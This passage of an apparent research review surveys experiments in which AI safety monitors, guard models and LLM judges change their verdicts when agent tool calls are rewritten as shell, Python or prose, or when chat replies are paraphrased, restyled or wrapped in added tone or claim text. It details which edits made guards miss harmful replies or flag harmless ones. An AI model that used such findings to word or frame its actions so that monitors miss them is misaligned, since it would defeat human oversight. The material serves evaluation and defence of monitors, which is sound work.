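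The prose version had the smallest effect overall. Its excess flip rate was at most 3 points for the seven monitors that could process it (counting Gemini twice). Gemini again changed no verdicts on AgentDojo, but it also wrote the sentences, and a model may judge its own wording more easily. The other four monitors, all guards, returned no verdict on the prose steps because they need the tool name and the arguments as separate fields.

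### Four of the five guards flagged many more harmless steps

The shell version affected the guard models' results very differently. The table shows AgentDojo results for the original and shell versions. The shell figures are calculated from the original rates and the published changes. Balanced accuracy is the average of the share of harmful steps that the monitor flags and the share of harmless steps that it lets through. A monitor that flags everything, nothing or a random selection scores about 0.5.

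| Guard | False positive rate | Recall | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| StepGuard | 4% → 4% | 99% → 99% | 0.98 → 0.98 |
| TS-Guard | 8% → 29% | 88% → 95% | 0.90 → 0.83 |
| ShieldAgent | 40% → 67% | 91% → 97% | 0.76 → 0.66 |
| AgentDoG | 63% → 92% | 100% → 100% | 0.69 → 0.54 |
| Safiron | 16% → 63% | 31% → 66% | 0.57 → 0.51 |

The false positive rates of the four affected guards rose by 21 to 47 points. The wrapper placebo could account for at most 6 points of the increase for any of these guards, even if every verdict it flipped had been a harmless step becoming flagged. Under the shell version, Safiron flagged 63% of harmless steps and 66% of harmful ones, so it barely distinguished between them.

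The Python version also raised false positive rates, but by less. The increase was about 5 points for TS-Guard and Safiron, 13 for ShieldAgent and 19 for AgentDoG. On AgentHarm, the shell version raised the same four guards' rates by 11 to 17 points. Some of those rates had little room to rise. For example, AgentDoG already flagged 88% of the harmless steps in their original format.

Very few harmful steps got through because of the shell version. Of the 352 unsafe steps on AgentDojo, TS-Guard and Safiron each missed three that they had caught in JSON, StepGuard missed one, and the other two guards missed none. The practical problem with putting one of these guards in front of a coding agent would be blocked harmless work. If TS-Guard reviewed 1,000 harmless shell commands like these, it would block about 290 of them, compared with 78 if they were written in JSON.

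### What happened to TS-Guard

TS-Guard is the most informative of the four because it started from a good baseline and was built to judge single steps. Its AgentDojo counts below are reconstructed from the published rates.

| | Original | Newly flagged | No longer flagged | Shell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless steps flagged (of 868) | 68 | 196 | 12 | 252 |
| Harmful steps flagged (of 352) | 311 | 26 | 3 | 334 |

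TS-Guard's false positive rate rose from 7.8% in the original format to 29% in the shell version, a net increase of 184 blocked harmless steps. Since 196 harmless steps were newly blocked, about 12 that were blocked in the original format must have been allowed in the shell version. The share of its flags that were correct fell from 82% to 57%.

Recall also rose, by 6.6 points. Lowering the threshold for flagging would raise both rates too, so TS-Guard might simply have begun flagging steps more readily. Demirkiran and Ernstberger instead conclude that it became worse at distinguishing harmful steps from harmless ones, citing a fall in balanced accuracy from 0.903 to 0.829. The fall alone doesn't prove this, since lowering a threshold too far also reduces balanced accuracy.

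The Python results strengthen the case that the shell version did more than make TS-Guard more cautious. Under the Python version, TS-Guard's recall rose by 6.0 points and its false positive rate by 5.3, leaving balanced accuracy at about 0.906. The guard seems to have become more cautious, flagging more harmful and harmless steps but separating them as well as before. It caught about 94% of harmful steps and flagged 13% of harmless ones. Under the shell version, it caught 95% and flagged 29%. Greater caution alone should not have added 16 points of false positives for one more point of recall.

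Signal detection theory has a measure for this. It treats a monitor as giving each step a suspicion score, with harmful and harmless scores each following a normal distribution of the same width. The distance between the two distributions is

$$d' = z(\text{recall}) - z(\text{false positive rate})$$

where $z$ converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations. Moving the threshold changes both rates but leaves $d'$ the same. For TS-Guard, $d'$ is about 2.6 in the original format, 2.7 under Python and 2.2 under shell. With its original $d'$, TS-Guard could have reached 95% recall at a false positive rate of about 17%. On this model, caution explains roughly 9 of the 21 added points and lost discrimination the other 12. The split is only approximate, because TS-Guard returns labels rather than scores and because the recall estimate depends on a net gain of just 23 harmful steps.

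On AgentHarm, the shell version raised TS-Guard's false positive rate by 12.6 points but did not raise its recall, which was already 98%. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger ranked eight of the monitors on AgentHarm, TS-Guard fell from fifth to last. Kendall's tau, which is 1 when two rankings agree on every pair, was 0.79. Reversing three of the 28 pairs gives that value, so TS-Guard's fall past three other monitors probably accounts for the whole change in the ranking.

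TS-Guard's false positive rate rose most on the ASB benchmark. Mou and colleagues trained the guard on three of ASB's ten subject areas and tested it on the other seven, where its 95% accuracy implies a false positive rate of about 4%. Demirkiran and Ernstberger ran it on 4,826 of those test steps. Writing the tool calls as shell commands raised its false positive rate by 37.8 points (95% interval 35.4 to 40.1) and its recall by 1.5 points. Gemini's verdicts on the same steps flipped no more often than under the placebo. But in JSON, Gemini caught only 67% of the harmful ASB steps, compared with TS-Guard's 97%. An operator choosing between them on the JSON results would reasonably have picked TS-Guard, and could not have known from those results that its false positive rate would rise so much with shell commands.

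The effect may be larger on ASB because TS-Guard had learned what ordinary ASB calls look like and the shell version looked different, but nobody has tested this.

### What the experiment leaves open

The cause of StepGuard's stability is unknown. Size doesn't explain it, because StepGuard and AgentDoG both have 4 billion parameters. Training on JSON doesn't explain it either, because TS-Guard was also trained on JSON. StepGuard receives the tool name and arguments as a parsed record instead of the full text of the step, but so do AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron, whose results all changed with the format. Zheng and colleagues trained StepGuard on safe and unsafe actions that share the same context, which may have helped, but they did not design the training to make it stable across formats. Demirkiran and Ernstberger say that five guards are too few to identify which property makes a guard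 stable.

The count of four out of five monitors whose verdicts changed with format should be interpreted with care. AgentDoG, ShieldAgent and Safiron judge whole trajectories or plans, so Demirkiran and Ernstberger had to use adapters to apply them to single steps, and all three performed poorly before any rewriting. Their verdicts depended on format in this setup, which may not have been the one their developers intended. Only TS-Guard and StepGuard were built for this task, and the verdicts of just one of them changed with format.

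It is also unclear whether the guards had trouble reading shell commands or treated the use of a shell as dangerous. The wrapper placebo doesn't separate these explanations, because it adds a Python tool that the agent never calls. TS-Guard's results fit the second explanation somewhat better, because its false positive rate on AgentDojo didn't change when the calls were written in English prose, which is further from JSON than a shell command is. A further test would pass the original JSON to a tool named execute_bash. If false positives rose as much as they did with shell commands, the guard would be reacting to the tool and not to the syntax. Those false positives would still be errors, since a shell command that only books a room is no more harmful than the JSON call that does the same.

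Each hosted monitor was run only once, so an excess of 1 or 2 points could be noise that the placebo did not capture, but a rise of 21 points could not. Each format was tested in only one style. The execution tools were also fictional, whereas real coding agents write longer scripts that combine several actions, and many of their commands are standard ones that may have been in a guard's training data. The effect on real agents could therefore be larger or smaller than the one measured here.

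### Skill with structured data

Guards may do badly on tool calls because they are poor at reading structured text in general. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026) found evidence for this in *TraceSafe*, which tested 13 general-purpose models and 7 guardrails. They took successful agent runs, used a program to insert a fault into one step of each, and cut the run off at that point. Their benchmark has more than 1,000 runs and 12 kinds of fault, including planted instructions and leaked passwords or keys.

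Chen and colleagues then compared the models' scores with their results on other benchmarks. The scores had a correlation of about 0.8 with a test of spotting claims that structured source data doesn't support, 0.63 with a coding benchmark, and only 0.05 with resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to make a model ignore its safety training. Chen and colleagues conclude that skill with structured data is the main bottleneck and that safety training matters less.

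But *TraceSafe* compares different models on the same text and never changes the format of a run. Those models differ in size, training data, age and general ability as well as in how well they read JSON. A more capable model would tend to do better on both tests, so the scores would correlate even if reading JSON were not the obstacle. *TOOLROSETTA* rewrites the step and compares each monitor with itself on the two versions. The monitor's size, training and ability stay the same, so the rewriting is the only deliberate difference.

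The choice of faults probably strengthens the correlation too. Seven of the 12 kinds concern the tool interface, such as a call to a tool that doesn't exist, an argument nobody asked for or a missing type in a tool's definition. Finding these faults is, almost by definition, a structured-data task. An equally strong correlation for planted instructions alone would be more surprising.

The yes-or-no results also explain little. When Chen and colleagues asked for a simple verdict, no model had a balanced accuracy above 63%. General-purpose models tended to flag nearly everything, while several guard models flagged almost nothing. GPT-5 mini, without a list of faults to look for, flagged 86% of faulty runs and 83% of sound ones. Llama Guard 3 flagged 19% of faulty runs and 2.5% of sound ones. When the models had to name the broad category of fault or call the run benign, Qwen3-14B's balanced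 accuracy rose from 48% to 84%. The way an experimenter asks for the verdict can evidently matter as much as the choice of model.

The two studies are compatible, since models that read code well could be both more accurate on *TraceSafe* and more stable under *TOOLROSETTA*. But Demirkiran and Ernstberger didn't measure skill with structured data, and Chen and colleagues didn't measure whether verdicts flipped when the format changed. Somebody would have to measure both in the same monitors to find out whether skill with structured data explains stability.

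### Conversions that change or lose content

Other studies have also converted agent records from one form to another, but none holds the content as fixed as *TOOLROSETTA* does. In *UniGuard*, Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026) had a language model rewrite 1,000 safety cases as conversations, agent runs and multi-agent runs to create training data for a guard. They note that the versions expose different evidence about the same situation. A guard could therefore have good reason to judge two of them differently.

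Pham and colleagues found that an existing chat guard, the smallest Qwen3Guard, barely connected different versions of the same case. When they searched its internal representations for the closest match to one version, they found another version of the same case only 3% of the time. On ATBench, a benchmark of agent runs, chat guards scored between 7 and 10 out of 100 on a measure that combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. The smallest Qwen3Guard scored between 66 and 86 on ordinary prompts and replies. But ATBench differs in its cases as well as its format, so the gap can't be attributed to format.

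A conversion can also go wrong without anyone noticing. *Does the Judge See What the Evaluation Requires?* (Xia, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studied a pipeline that turned recorded runs into text for AI judges, which had to decide whether a step was a mistake rather than whether it was unsafe. The conversion program copied the agent's messages but left out every structured tool call. Agents often put an action only in the tool call, so 53 of the 60 steps being judged appeared blank.

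Xia and colleagues restored the calls and ran five judges on both versions. Each figure below is the number of steps, out of 30, that a judge flagged in both of two runs. Each record given to the judges ended at the step being judged.

| Judge | Mistaken steps: calls missing | Mistaken steps: calls restored | Correct steps: calls missing | Correct steps: calls restored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 2 | 20 | 0 | 2 |
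| Claude Sonnet 5 | 8 | 21 | 7 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 22 | 19 | 15 | 9 |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 22 | 20 | 23 | 7 |
| Qwen3.6 27B | 21 | 19 | 17 | 7 |

Restoring the calls let the two Claude judges find many more mistakes and reduced false alarms from the other three judges. Claude Opus 5 had declined to give a verdict on any of the mistaken steps whose calls were missing. GPT-5.6 Luna had flagged 20 of the 26 mistaken steps with missing calls and 22 of the 27 correct ones, so no one could tell from its flags that the action was missing.

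A consistency test wouldn't count these changes as flips, because the two versions contained different information. But an experimenter who didn't know about the missing calls could easily have mistaken the changes for an effect of format. The pipeline's own checks passed because the records matched their stored hashes. A matching hash shows that a file hasn't changed since it was saved, but the program had saved these records with the calls already missing. A round-trip check like the one in *TOOLROSETTA* would have failed immediately, because a tool call can't be recovered from a blank step. The study covers one pipeline and 30 runs, so it can't show how common such errors are.

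Software around a monitor can cause a similar problem. Liao (2026), in *Monitor-Validity Failures*, confirmed 18 cases across 11 software projects in which evidence didn't reach a monitor or the monitor's finding didn't reach the decision. In some, the content had moved to a field that the monitor didn't read. In another, a detector correctly reported a match, but the surrounding software didn't issue a block. A consistency test of the whole system could record a flip in either situation even if the monitor's model were insensitive to format. To tell whether the model or the surrounding software caused the flip, an experimenter needs to save the exact text that the model received and the verdict it returned for both versions.

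## Experiments that reword a response or add text around it

Most experiments on wording have tested single chat responses, not agent runs. In these experiments, a user asks for something harmful, a model replies, and a judge or guard model decides whether the reply is unsafe.

Agents write prose in their rationales, in messages to the user, and inside tool calls, such as the body of an email asking Harbour House for a late check-in. A monitor that is sensitive to the wording of chat replies could also be sensitive to the wording of this prose. Claude Code's monitor doesn't receive the agent's messages, but it does receive any text the agent puts into a tool call. The effect may differ in size, though, because a chat judge usually receives a plainly harmful request and only has to decide whether the reply complied. An agent monitor's verdict depends more on who asked for the action and what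 happened before it, and rewording changes neither. In the closest agent test, Demirkiran and Ernstberger rewrote tool calls as English sentences, which flipped at most 3 percentage points more verdicts than their placebo did.

Two studies reworded the prose in agent runs, but both also removed evidence. *PreAct-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for predictive monitoring, used a language model to rewrite agent steps in neutral language, with instructions to keep the actions and details but remove any language that signalled deception or strategic intent. *Strained Coherence* (2026) tested a detector for coding agents that acknowledge a conflict in their reasoning and then act without resolving it. Claude Sonnet 4.6 paraphrased the reasoning in eight flagged runs, keeping the technical content but softening the words that marked the conflict. A monitor should take account of an admitted conflict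 or a sign of deception, so a changed verdict after either rewrite might not be an error. *Strained Coherence* also paraphrased only eight runs, so one changed verdict would shift the rate of changed verdicts by 12.5 percentage points.

### Changing the style of a response

An early experiment shows how much a response's style can affect a guard model's verdict. In *Know Thy Judge*, Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025) took 100 chat responses, half of them harmful, and had a language model rewrite each one as bullet points, a news report and a narrative. The model had to keep the meaning, information and keywords. Four guard models then classified every version. The table shows how many of the 50 harmful responses each guard missed.

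| Guard | Original | Bullet points | News report | Narrative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 6 | 7 | 12 | 18 |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 25 | 24 | 26 | 35 |
| WildGuard | 1 | 1 | 1 | 6 |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 |

The narrative style raised the HarmBench classifier's miss rate from 0.12 to 0.36, or 12 more missed responses out of 50. Bullet points changed no guard's number of missed responses by more than one.

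To check the rewrites, Eiras and colleagues had people label the new versions as harmful or harmless without seeing the original labels. The new labels matched the old ones for 99% to 100% of the responses, depending on the style. This shows that harmful responses stayed harmful, but not that they kept the same content. In the paper's example, the narrative version is much more ornate than the original and adds dialogue, which might make it less useful to somebody who wanted to act on it. But the guards only had to classify responses as harmful or harmless, which is what the human labels checked.

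The HarmBench classifier's result is hard to attribute to chance. The paper doesn't give the number of flips in each direction, but even in the least favourable case, where the classifier caught all six responses it had missed before and missed 18 that it had caught, the exact McNemar test gives a p-value of 0.02. WildGuard's five extra misses are weaker evidence, since the p-value is at least 0.06 however the flips were divided. Nobody ran the originals a second time, so we don't know how often the verdicts would change without any edit, though these were open models running at temperature zero.

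Three of the guards also flagged fewer harmless responses in the narrative style, so part of the change may be greater leniency. ShieldGemma's results fit that explanation well. Its recall fell from 50% to 30% and its false positive rate from 10% to 4%, so $d'$, which measures how well a monitor separates harmful from harmless outputs, stayed at about 1.2 to 1.3. The HarmBench classifier's $d'$ fell from about 1.9 to 1.4, so it probably became both more lenient and worse at telling the two apart. Both estimates are rough because they rest on 50 responses of each kind.

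Unusual styles can also push verdicts the other way, from safe to unsafe. Pinneri and Louizos ran six guards on responses rewritten in four styles, including legal language and pirate talk. Among responses that a guard had confidently scored as safe, ordinary paraphrases flipped fewer than 1%, while at least one of the unusual styles flipped between 6% and 49%, depending on the guard. If the originals were harmless, these flips were false alarms. Agents rarely use pirate talk, but they do write legal text, dramatic marketing copy and fiction when users ask for it.

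### Ordinary paraphrase

Pinneri and Louizos's main experiment used plainer rewording. Qwen 1.5 4B, a small language model, wrote replies to prompts from ToxiGen, a collection of statements about minority groups. The same model paraphrased the replies and judged which paraphrases kept the meaning. The table shows the share of replies for which at least one accepted paraphrase flipped the guard's verdict.

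| Guard | Originally confident "unsafe" | Ambiguous | Originally confident "safe" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 50% | 83% | 0.25% |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 75% | 77% | 0.80% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 8B | 60% | 24% | 0.06% |
| Granite Guardian 3.1 2B | 36% | 49% | 0.77% |
| ShieldGemma 9B | 39% | 50% | 0.58% |
| ShieldGemma 2B | 53% | 51% | 0.49% |

The first column looks alarming, because a guard that is confident a reply is unsafe should not change its mind when someone rewords it. But very few replies lie behind these figures. The paper doesn't report the size of each group, and a rate of 60% could come from as few as five replies. For the two Llama Guard models, it does report eight flip rates each, based on different ways of grouping the same replies, and all of them fit the following counts. (Multiples of these counts would fit too, with the same percentages.)

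| Guard | Confident "unsafe" | Ambiguous | Confident "safe" | All replies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 9 of 18 | 10 of 12 | 5 of 2,029 | 24 of 2,059 (1.2%) |
| Llama Guard 3 1B | 21 of 28 | 20 of 26 | 16 of 2,005 | 57 of 2,059 (2.8%) |

Ordinary paraphrase flipped about 1% of the larger model's verdicts, even though a verdict counted as flipped if any one of several paraphrases changed it. The published average of 44.5% is much higher because it weights the three groups equally.

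The flips were still concentrated among replies flagged as unsafe, where they matter most. The larger Llama Guard flagged 22 of the 2,059 replies, but it passed at least one paraphrase of 13 of them. Part of this is a selection effect. With so few replies flagged, some were probably flagged because their particular wording happened to produce an extreme score, and almost any rewording would bring the score back towards the average. That would still be sensitivity to wording, but it would be weak evidence of how the guard treats plainly harmful replies. The replies also had no human safety labels, so we don't know how many of the 22 should have been flagged.

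#### Did the paraphrases keep the meaning?

Pinneri and Louizos introduce the problem with two refusals that don't mean exactly the same thing. A guard gave "I am sorry, I cannot answer that" a safety score of 0.98 and "I cannot engage in unsafe conversations" a score of 0.41. The second refusal also says that the conversation is unsafe, while the first gives no reason. The change in verdict is still an error, because the guard was judging whether the reply was safe, and a refusal is safe with or without a reason. The pair therefore shows that a guard can misclassify a harmless refusal, which is a slightly different fault from giving different verdicts on two replies with the same meaning.

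Other pairs may not have the same meaning. The larger Llama Guard's score rose from 0.21 to 0.90 when "Don't let anyone in" became "Prevent any unauthorized access". The original sentence excludes everyone, whereas the paraphrase excludes only people without permission. In a conversation about a minority group, that difference could determine whether the reply is discriminatory, so the change in verdict may have been correct.

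The automatic check on meaning was too weak to remove all such cases. Pinneri and Louizos tested it on a standard set of sentence pairs that people had rated for similarity. They counted a pair as equivalent if its rating was at least 4 out of 5, and 64% of the pairs the check accepted met that threshold. The main text reports precision above 90%, but that required either a looser definition of equivalence or a stricter cut-off that accepted only 6.5% of the true paraphrases.

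The 64% figure probably understates how well the check worked in the experiment. Only a quarter of the pairs in the standard set were equivalent, while most paraphrases written by a model probably are. The check accepted 57% of equivalent pairs and about 10% of the others, so if 80% of the candidate paraphrases were equivalent, about 96% of the accepted ones would be too. But a reply counts as flipped if even one paraphrase changes the verdict, and with ten accepted paraphrases per reply, about a third of the replies would have at least one that wasn't equivalent. For a harmless reply, such a paraphrase is usually harmless too, so few verdicts would flip. A paraphrase that loses the hostile part of a hostile reply is much more likely to flip the verdict, and the high flip rates are for hostile replies.

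A small set of refusals written and checked by hand avoids this problem. The larger Llama Guard gave each wording an average safety score above 0.95 across the prompts. But for most wordings, the score was more than 0.9 below the original refusal's on at least one prompt. A guard can therefore judge a wording correctly after almost every request and still misjudge it badly after a particular one, and an average over prompts would hide that failure.

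#### High agreement can mean very little

Vishnubhotla, Vajjala and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories*, tested six general-purpose models as judges on more difficult material. They collected 300 responses to requests for advice in regulated fields, such as finance, and for automated decisions, such as whom to hire. A model then rewrote each response in ten ways. The table shows how consistently three of the judges answered the question "Is the response safe?" across the versions. Krippendorff's alpha, like Cohen's kappa, measures agreement beyond chance. It is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance.

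| Judge | Agreement across versions | Krippendorff's alpha |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 98.9% | 0.13 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 84.8% | 0.65 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 77.9% | 0.34 |

GPT-4o-mini had the highest agreement of the six judges but one of the lowest alphas. It gave nearly every response the same verdict, so its agreement would have been almost as high if it had assigned the few exceptions at random. Claude Haiku's verdicts changed more often, but they depended much more on which response it was judging.

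These figures can't show how often form alone changes a verdict. Two of the ten rewrites made the response's recommendation stronger or more cautious, and others made the response longer or shorter. Confident financial advice may well be less safe than the same advice with reservations, and a shortened response may lose a warning. Vishnubhotla and colleagues combined the results for all ten rewrites, so readers can't separate the effect of a change in tone from that of a stronger recommendation. They also ran the judges at the default temperature and didn't rerun them on the original responses, so the disagreements include random variation between runs.

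A clearer error appeared among the translations. Gemini 2.5 Flash rated one response safe in English but unsafe in Hindi, citing a lack of warnings in the Hindi version, although the English version lacked them too. Across English and five other languages, the judges' agreement with themselves on safety ranged from 80% to 100% for the advice and decision cases and from 85% to 97% for violence and crime. Mistakes by Google Translate, which produced the translations, may explain some of the disagreement.

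### Changing only the layout

Layout edits don't change the words, so it is much easier to be sure they preserve meaning. In *Judge Reliability Harness*, Dev, Sloan and colleagues (2026) built a tool at the research organisation RAND that generates edited test cases for AI judges. It adds or removes blank lines, inserts extra spaces within lines, or indents lines. It also writes paraphrased, longer and shorter versions, and repeats some inputs unchanged.

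Dev and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick as judges on three sets of chat responses and essays. The judges gave yes-or-no verdicts on HarmBench and FORTRESS, which contain requests for harmful help, and graded the school essays in PERSUADE from 1 to 6. The table shows how often the judges gave the expected answer, averaged over all four.

| Change | HarmBench | FORTRESS | PERSUADE |
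|---|---|---|---|
| None (same input repeated) | 68% | 83% | 38% |
| Layout (range over three kinds) | 50–62% | 73–83% | 35–53% |
| Paraphrase | 72% | 58% | 60% |
| Longer version | 77% | 65% | 43% |

Only the HarmBench results really support Dev and colleagues' conclusion that layout changes generally do more damage than paraphrase. On HarmBench, scores for the three layout changes averaged 56%, which was lower than the score for paraphrase and the 68% for unchanged inputs. On FORTRESS, paraphrase lowered the score far more than layout did. On PERSUADE, scores were lower for layout changes than for paraphrase, but the judges did no worse on average with a changed layout than with the original essays, so the low scores must have had another cause. For three of the four judges on PERSUADE, the correlation between the judge's grades and the expected ones was also lower after paraphrase than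 after any layout change.

Dev and colleagues also used only about ten items per benchmark, so a single item could change one judge's score by as much as 10 points. All four judges read the same items, so one awkward item could lower all four scores. The scores also aren't flip rates, because they compare the judge's verdict with a target label rather than with its own first verdict. A judge that gave the same wrong answer before and after the edit would lose marks even though its verdict hadn't changed. Demirkiran and Ernstberger's whitespace placebo is better evidence on layout, because it covered over a thousand agent steps and compared each monitor with itself. It produced flip rates of at most 5.2%, though trailing whitespace is a milder change than new indentation.

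The tool can also edit agent transcripts, but those edits change the substance, so they test whether a judge gives the expected verdict after the change, not whether its verdict stays the same when only the form changes. A model edited 16 AgentHarm transcripts to violate the judge's criteria and another 16 to meet them. Three judges gave the expected verdict on 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations, and Claude Opus 4.5 did so on 11. People had to correct 14 of the 16 transcripts with violations before Dev and colleagues could use them, partly because the editing model's safety training made it tend to avoid adding harmful content.

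### Adding text and leaving the response intact

Adding text around a response avoids the doubts about paraphrase, because the original stays intact. Chen and Goldfarb-Tarrant (2025), in *Safer or Luckier?*, used this method with 11 judges that picked the safer of two responses. They added short fixed texts that had no bearing on safety, and in a separate condition had a model rephrase the response at greater length.

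Edits swayed judges much more when the judges compared a response with an edited copy of it than when they compared responses from different models. In the first test, the correct answer was always a tie, but in the worst case GPT-4 Turbo preferred the copy with added text in a net 97% of comparisons. In the second, more realistic test, adding the same text to one model's responses raised that model's win rate by 15 points with the same judge, the largest effect of any added text in that test. Longer rephrasing changed win rates by about 2 points at most, although it had moved some judges by up to 25% in the first test.

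A likely explanation is that when two responses are nearly identical, the judge can compare only the addition, while responses from different models usually differ in more important ways. Most agent monitors assess one action at a time, so neither test closely matches what they do, but the difference between the results suggests that the 97% does not measure how an addition affects ordinary verdicts.

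#### Tone and new claims

Zhou, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Style Over Substance*, ran a larger experiment with judges that assess one reply at a time. They took 600 replies from JailbreakBench, a public collection of attempts to get harmful answers out of models, half of them harmful and half refusals. They wrote nine short texts, six to make a harmful reply sound safe and three to make a refusal sound dangerous, and placed each one before or after the reply. A program confirmed that the reply was unchanged, byte for byte, in all 2,700 combinations.

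Five of the texts changed only the tone, for example by moralising, and the other four also made a new claim. Zhou and colleagues kept these groups apart because a critic could say that a new claim changes what the message means, even if the harmful content is still present. They counted a flip only when the judge's verdict on the original reply was correct. To estimate the noise floor, they ran most judges three times on the originals and counted the replies that didn't get the same verdict all three times.

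| Judge | Noise floor | Flips: tone only | Flips: new claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.5% | 2.1% | 6.2% |
| Llama Guard 4 | 0.3% | 1.7% | 5.3% |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b | 1.5% | 0.35% | 0.45% |

Llama Guard 4's noise floor comes from repeated runs on replies with added text, because Zhou and colleagues couldn't rerun it on the original replies. For every other language-model judge, tone-only additions flipped at most 0.6% of correct verdicts on average. DeepSeek-Chat's noise floor of 4.8% was higher than its flip rate under any of the nine texts, so the experiment can't show whether it was sensitive to them. The flip rate of the safeguard model, an OpenAI guard that classifies text against a written policy, never exceeded its noise floor. So a guard can be stable under these additions, although its makers' training methods may not be the reason. Llama Guard 4 was clearly not stable.

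Tone alone had a small and uncertain effect. The most effective tone-only text flipped 14 of one judge's correct verdicts (4.8%). The judge had been consistent on all 14 replies when it read the originals repeatedly. But the same text also led the judge to catch five harmful replies it had previously missed, and the difference between 14 and five was not statistically significant after correction for the number of tests. Zhou and colleagues describe the tone-only results as suggestive.

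Some additions made judges stricter. With either of two tone-only texts added, Claude Haiku 4.5 caught ten harmful replies it had missed in their original form and missed no new ones. Additions meant to make refusals sound dangerous flipped at most 2.3% of the language models' correct verdicts. One of these additions changed the verdict of a simple keyword filter, included for comparison, on all 287 refusals the filter had cleared.

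The largest effect on a language model came from a text that made a new claim, which flipped 19.9% of GPT-4o-mini's correct "unsafe" verdicts. The judge missed 58 harmful replies it had previously caught and caught two it had previously missed, so its recall fell from 97% to about 78%. A different text had the largest effect on Llama Guard 4, flipping 12.3% of its correct "unsafe" verdicts, so a test of one judge is a poor guide to another.

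Two people examined 145 items, including 100 flips, and found that the added text had not changed the content of any reply. They agreed that the judge's new verdict was wrong in 90 of the 100 flips. In the other ten, JailbreakBench had labelled the reply as a refusal although it contained harmful material. However, just over half of the 100 flips came from the keyword filter. One annotator was also an author, and the other, who was independent, checked only 40 of the items.

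How these results apply to code is uncertain. In the two worst cases, no verdict flipped on a reply about malware or hacking, out of 17 such replies for GPT-4o-mini and 15 for Llama Guard 4. If GPT-4o-mini had been as sensitive on those replies as on the rest, the chance of seeing no flips would have been only about 2%. For Llama Guard 4, which had a lower flip rate, it would have been about 14%. Zhou and colleagues suggest that an added sentence blends in with prose more easily than with code. If so, a monitor that reads mostly commands might be less affected than a chat judge, but 32 verdicts are too few to rely on.

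The experiment also left out the judges an operator would most want to know about, since its general-purpose judges were small or mid-range models. All the replies came from models that were already two generations old. Larger judges might be unaffected by the additions, or they might be affected by different ones.

### Voting and a different grading prompt

Running a judge several times and taking the majority verdict can reduce random errors. Zhou and colleagues tried this on the replies with added text, but most of the errors recurred from run to run. With three runs per reply, GPT-4o-mini's worst flip rate fell only from 19.9% to 18.2%, and all three verdicts were wrong for 14.4% of the replies. Llama Guard 4's errors were even more stable, with 11.9% of replies flipping on all three runs, compared with 12.3% on a single run.

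In the repeated runs, GPT-4o-mini's three verdicts disagreed on 0.5% of the original replies but on 10.0% of the same replies with the most effective text added. The usual practice of measuring noise only on the originals would miss this increase. Running the judge repeatedly on both versions distinguishes replies that now get inconsistent verdicts from those that the judge now consistently gets wrong.

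Changing the judge's instructions worked much better than voting. Zhou and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a shorter grading prompt that told it to grade only the harmful content and ignore tone, disclaimers and framing. The worst flip rate fell from 19.9% to 1.7%, or from 58 replies to five. With this prompt, each of the other five texts added to harmful replies flipped at most 0.3% of correct verdicts.

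The first prompt already included an instruction to assess content and not tone, so that instruction alone can't explain the improvement. The two prompts also differed in length, in how they described harmful content and in how they presented the question, and nobody has tested these differences separately. The second prompt doesn't seem to have made the verdicts more consistent by flagging more responses overall, because the published percentages imply that GPT-4o-mini correctly cleared about 260 of the 300 original refusals with either prompt.

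Sensitivity to added text is hard to describe as a fixed property of a model, because the same model was among the most sensitive judges with one prompt and among the most stable with another. An operator who changes a monitor's prompt would therefore need to repeat the consistency test, even if the model stays the same.

### Realistic changes or certain equivalence

Paraphrases resemble the variation a monitor will encounter in practice, since two agents, or one agent on two occasions, will describe the same action in different words. But some paraphrases change the meaning, and a flip rate counts a monitor's correct response to such a change as an error. Added text avoids this problem when the harmful reply is still present in full, because a judge that stops flagging it has made a mistake. But the flip rate then depends on which texts the experimenters thought of, and results from nine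 hand-written texts are weak evidence of how often a judge would change its verdict in ordinary use.

How often a monitor's verdict flips depends as much on which replies are tested as on how they are changed. Pinneri and Louizos found that paraphrase flipped the larger Llama Guard 3's verdict on 13 of the 22 replies it had flagged, while Zhou and colleagues found that tone-only additions flipped 1.7% of Llama Guard 4's correct verdicts. These results don't show that paraphrase is many times more disruptive, because the guards are different models and the flips were counted differently. The first figure counts a reply as flipped if any of several paraphrases changed the verdict, and it covers only a few unlabelled and possibly borderline replies. The second is an average over replies that were mostly clear cases.

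Eiras and colleagues' method is a useful compromise for natural rewording. New human labels can't prove that every detail survived, but they test whether the correct verdict stayed the same, which is what a monitor's operator needs to know. People must read every rewritten version, which takes a lot of work for long agent runs. The method also works only if the labellers see the same evidence as the monitor. Someone who reads only a reworded email to Harbour House can judge whether its contents are harmful, but not whether the traveller asked the agent to send it.

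## Experiments that change the agent's stated reasons or the apparent author

The action a monitor reviews usually comes with a rationale and sometimes with a note about who wrote or approved it, and it always has a position in a conversation. Several experiments have kept the action the same and changed one of these three things.

Whether the verdict should stay the same depends on what changed. Moving a booking at Harbour House from one message to another gives the monitor no new evidence about whether the booking is safe. Naming the action's author shouldn't matter much either if the monitor can read the whole action, although a reviewer who is unsure about some code could reasonably give weight to its author's record if the label is reliable. Removing the rationale is different because it can remove evidence of intent. Similarly, if a message includes the claim that the traveller has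 approved the price, a note that nobody has checked this is evidence, so deleting the note changes the substance even if the edit looks small.

### Judging an action in the model's own earlier turn

In a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 47% said their organisations relied on coding agents to review code that the same agents had written (Kerner, 2026, *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*). A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey.

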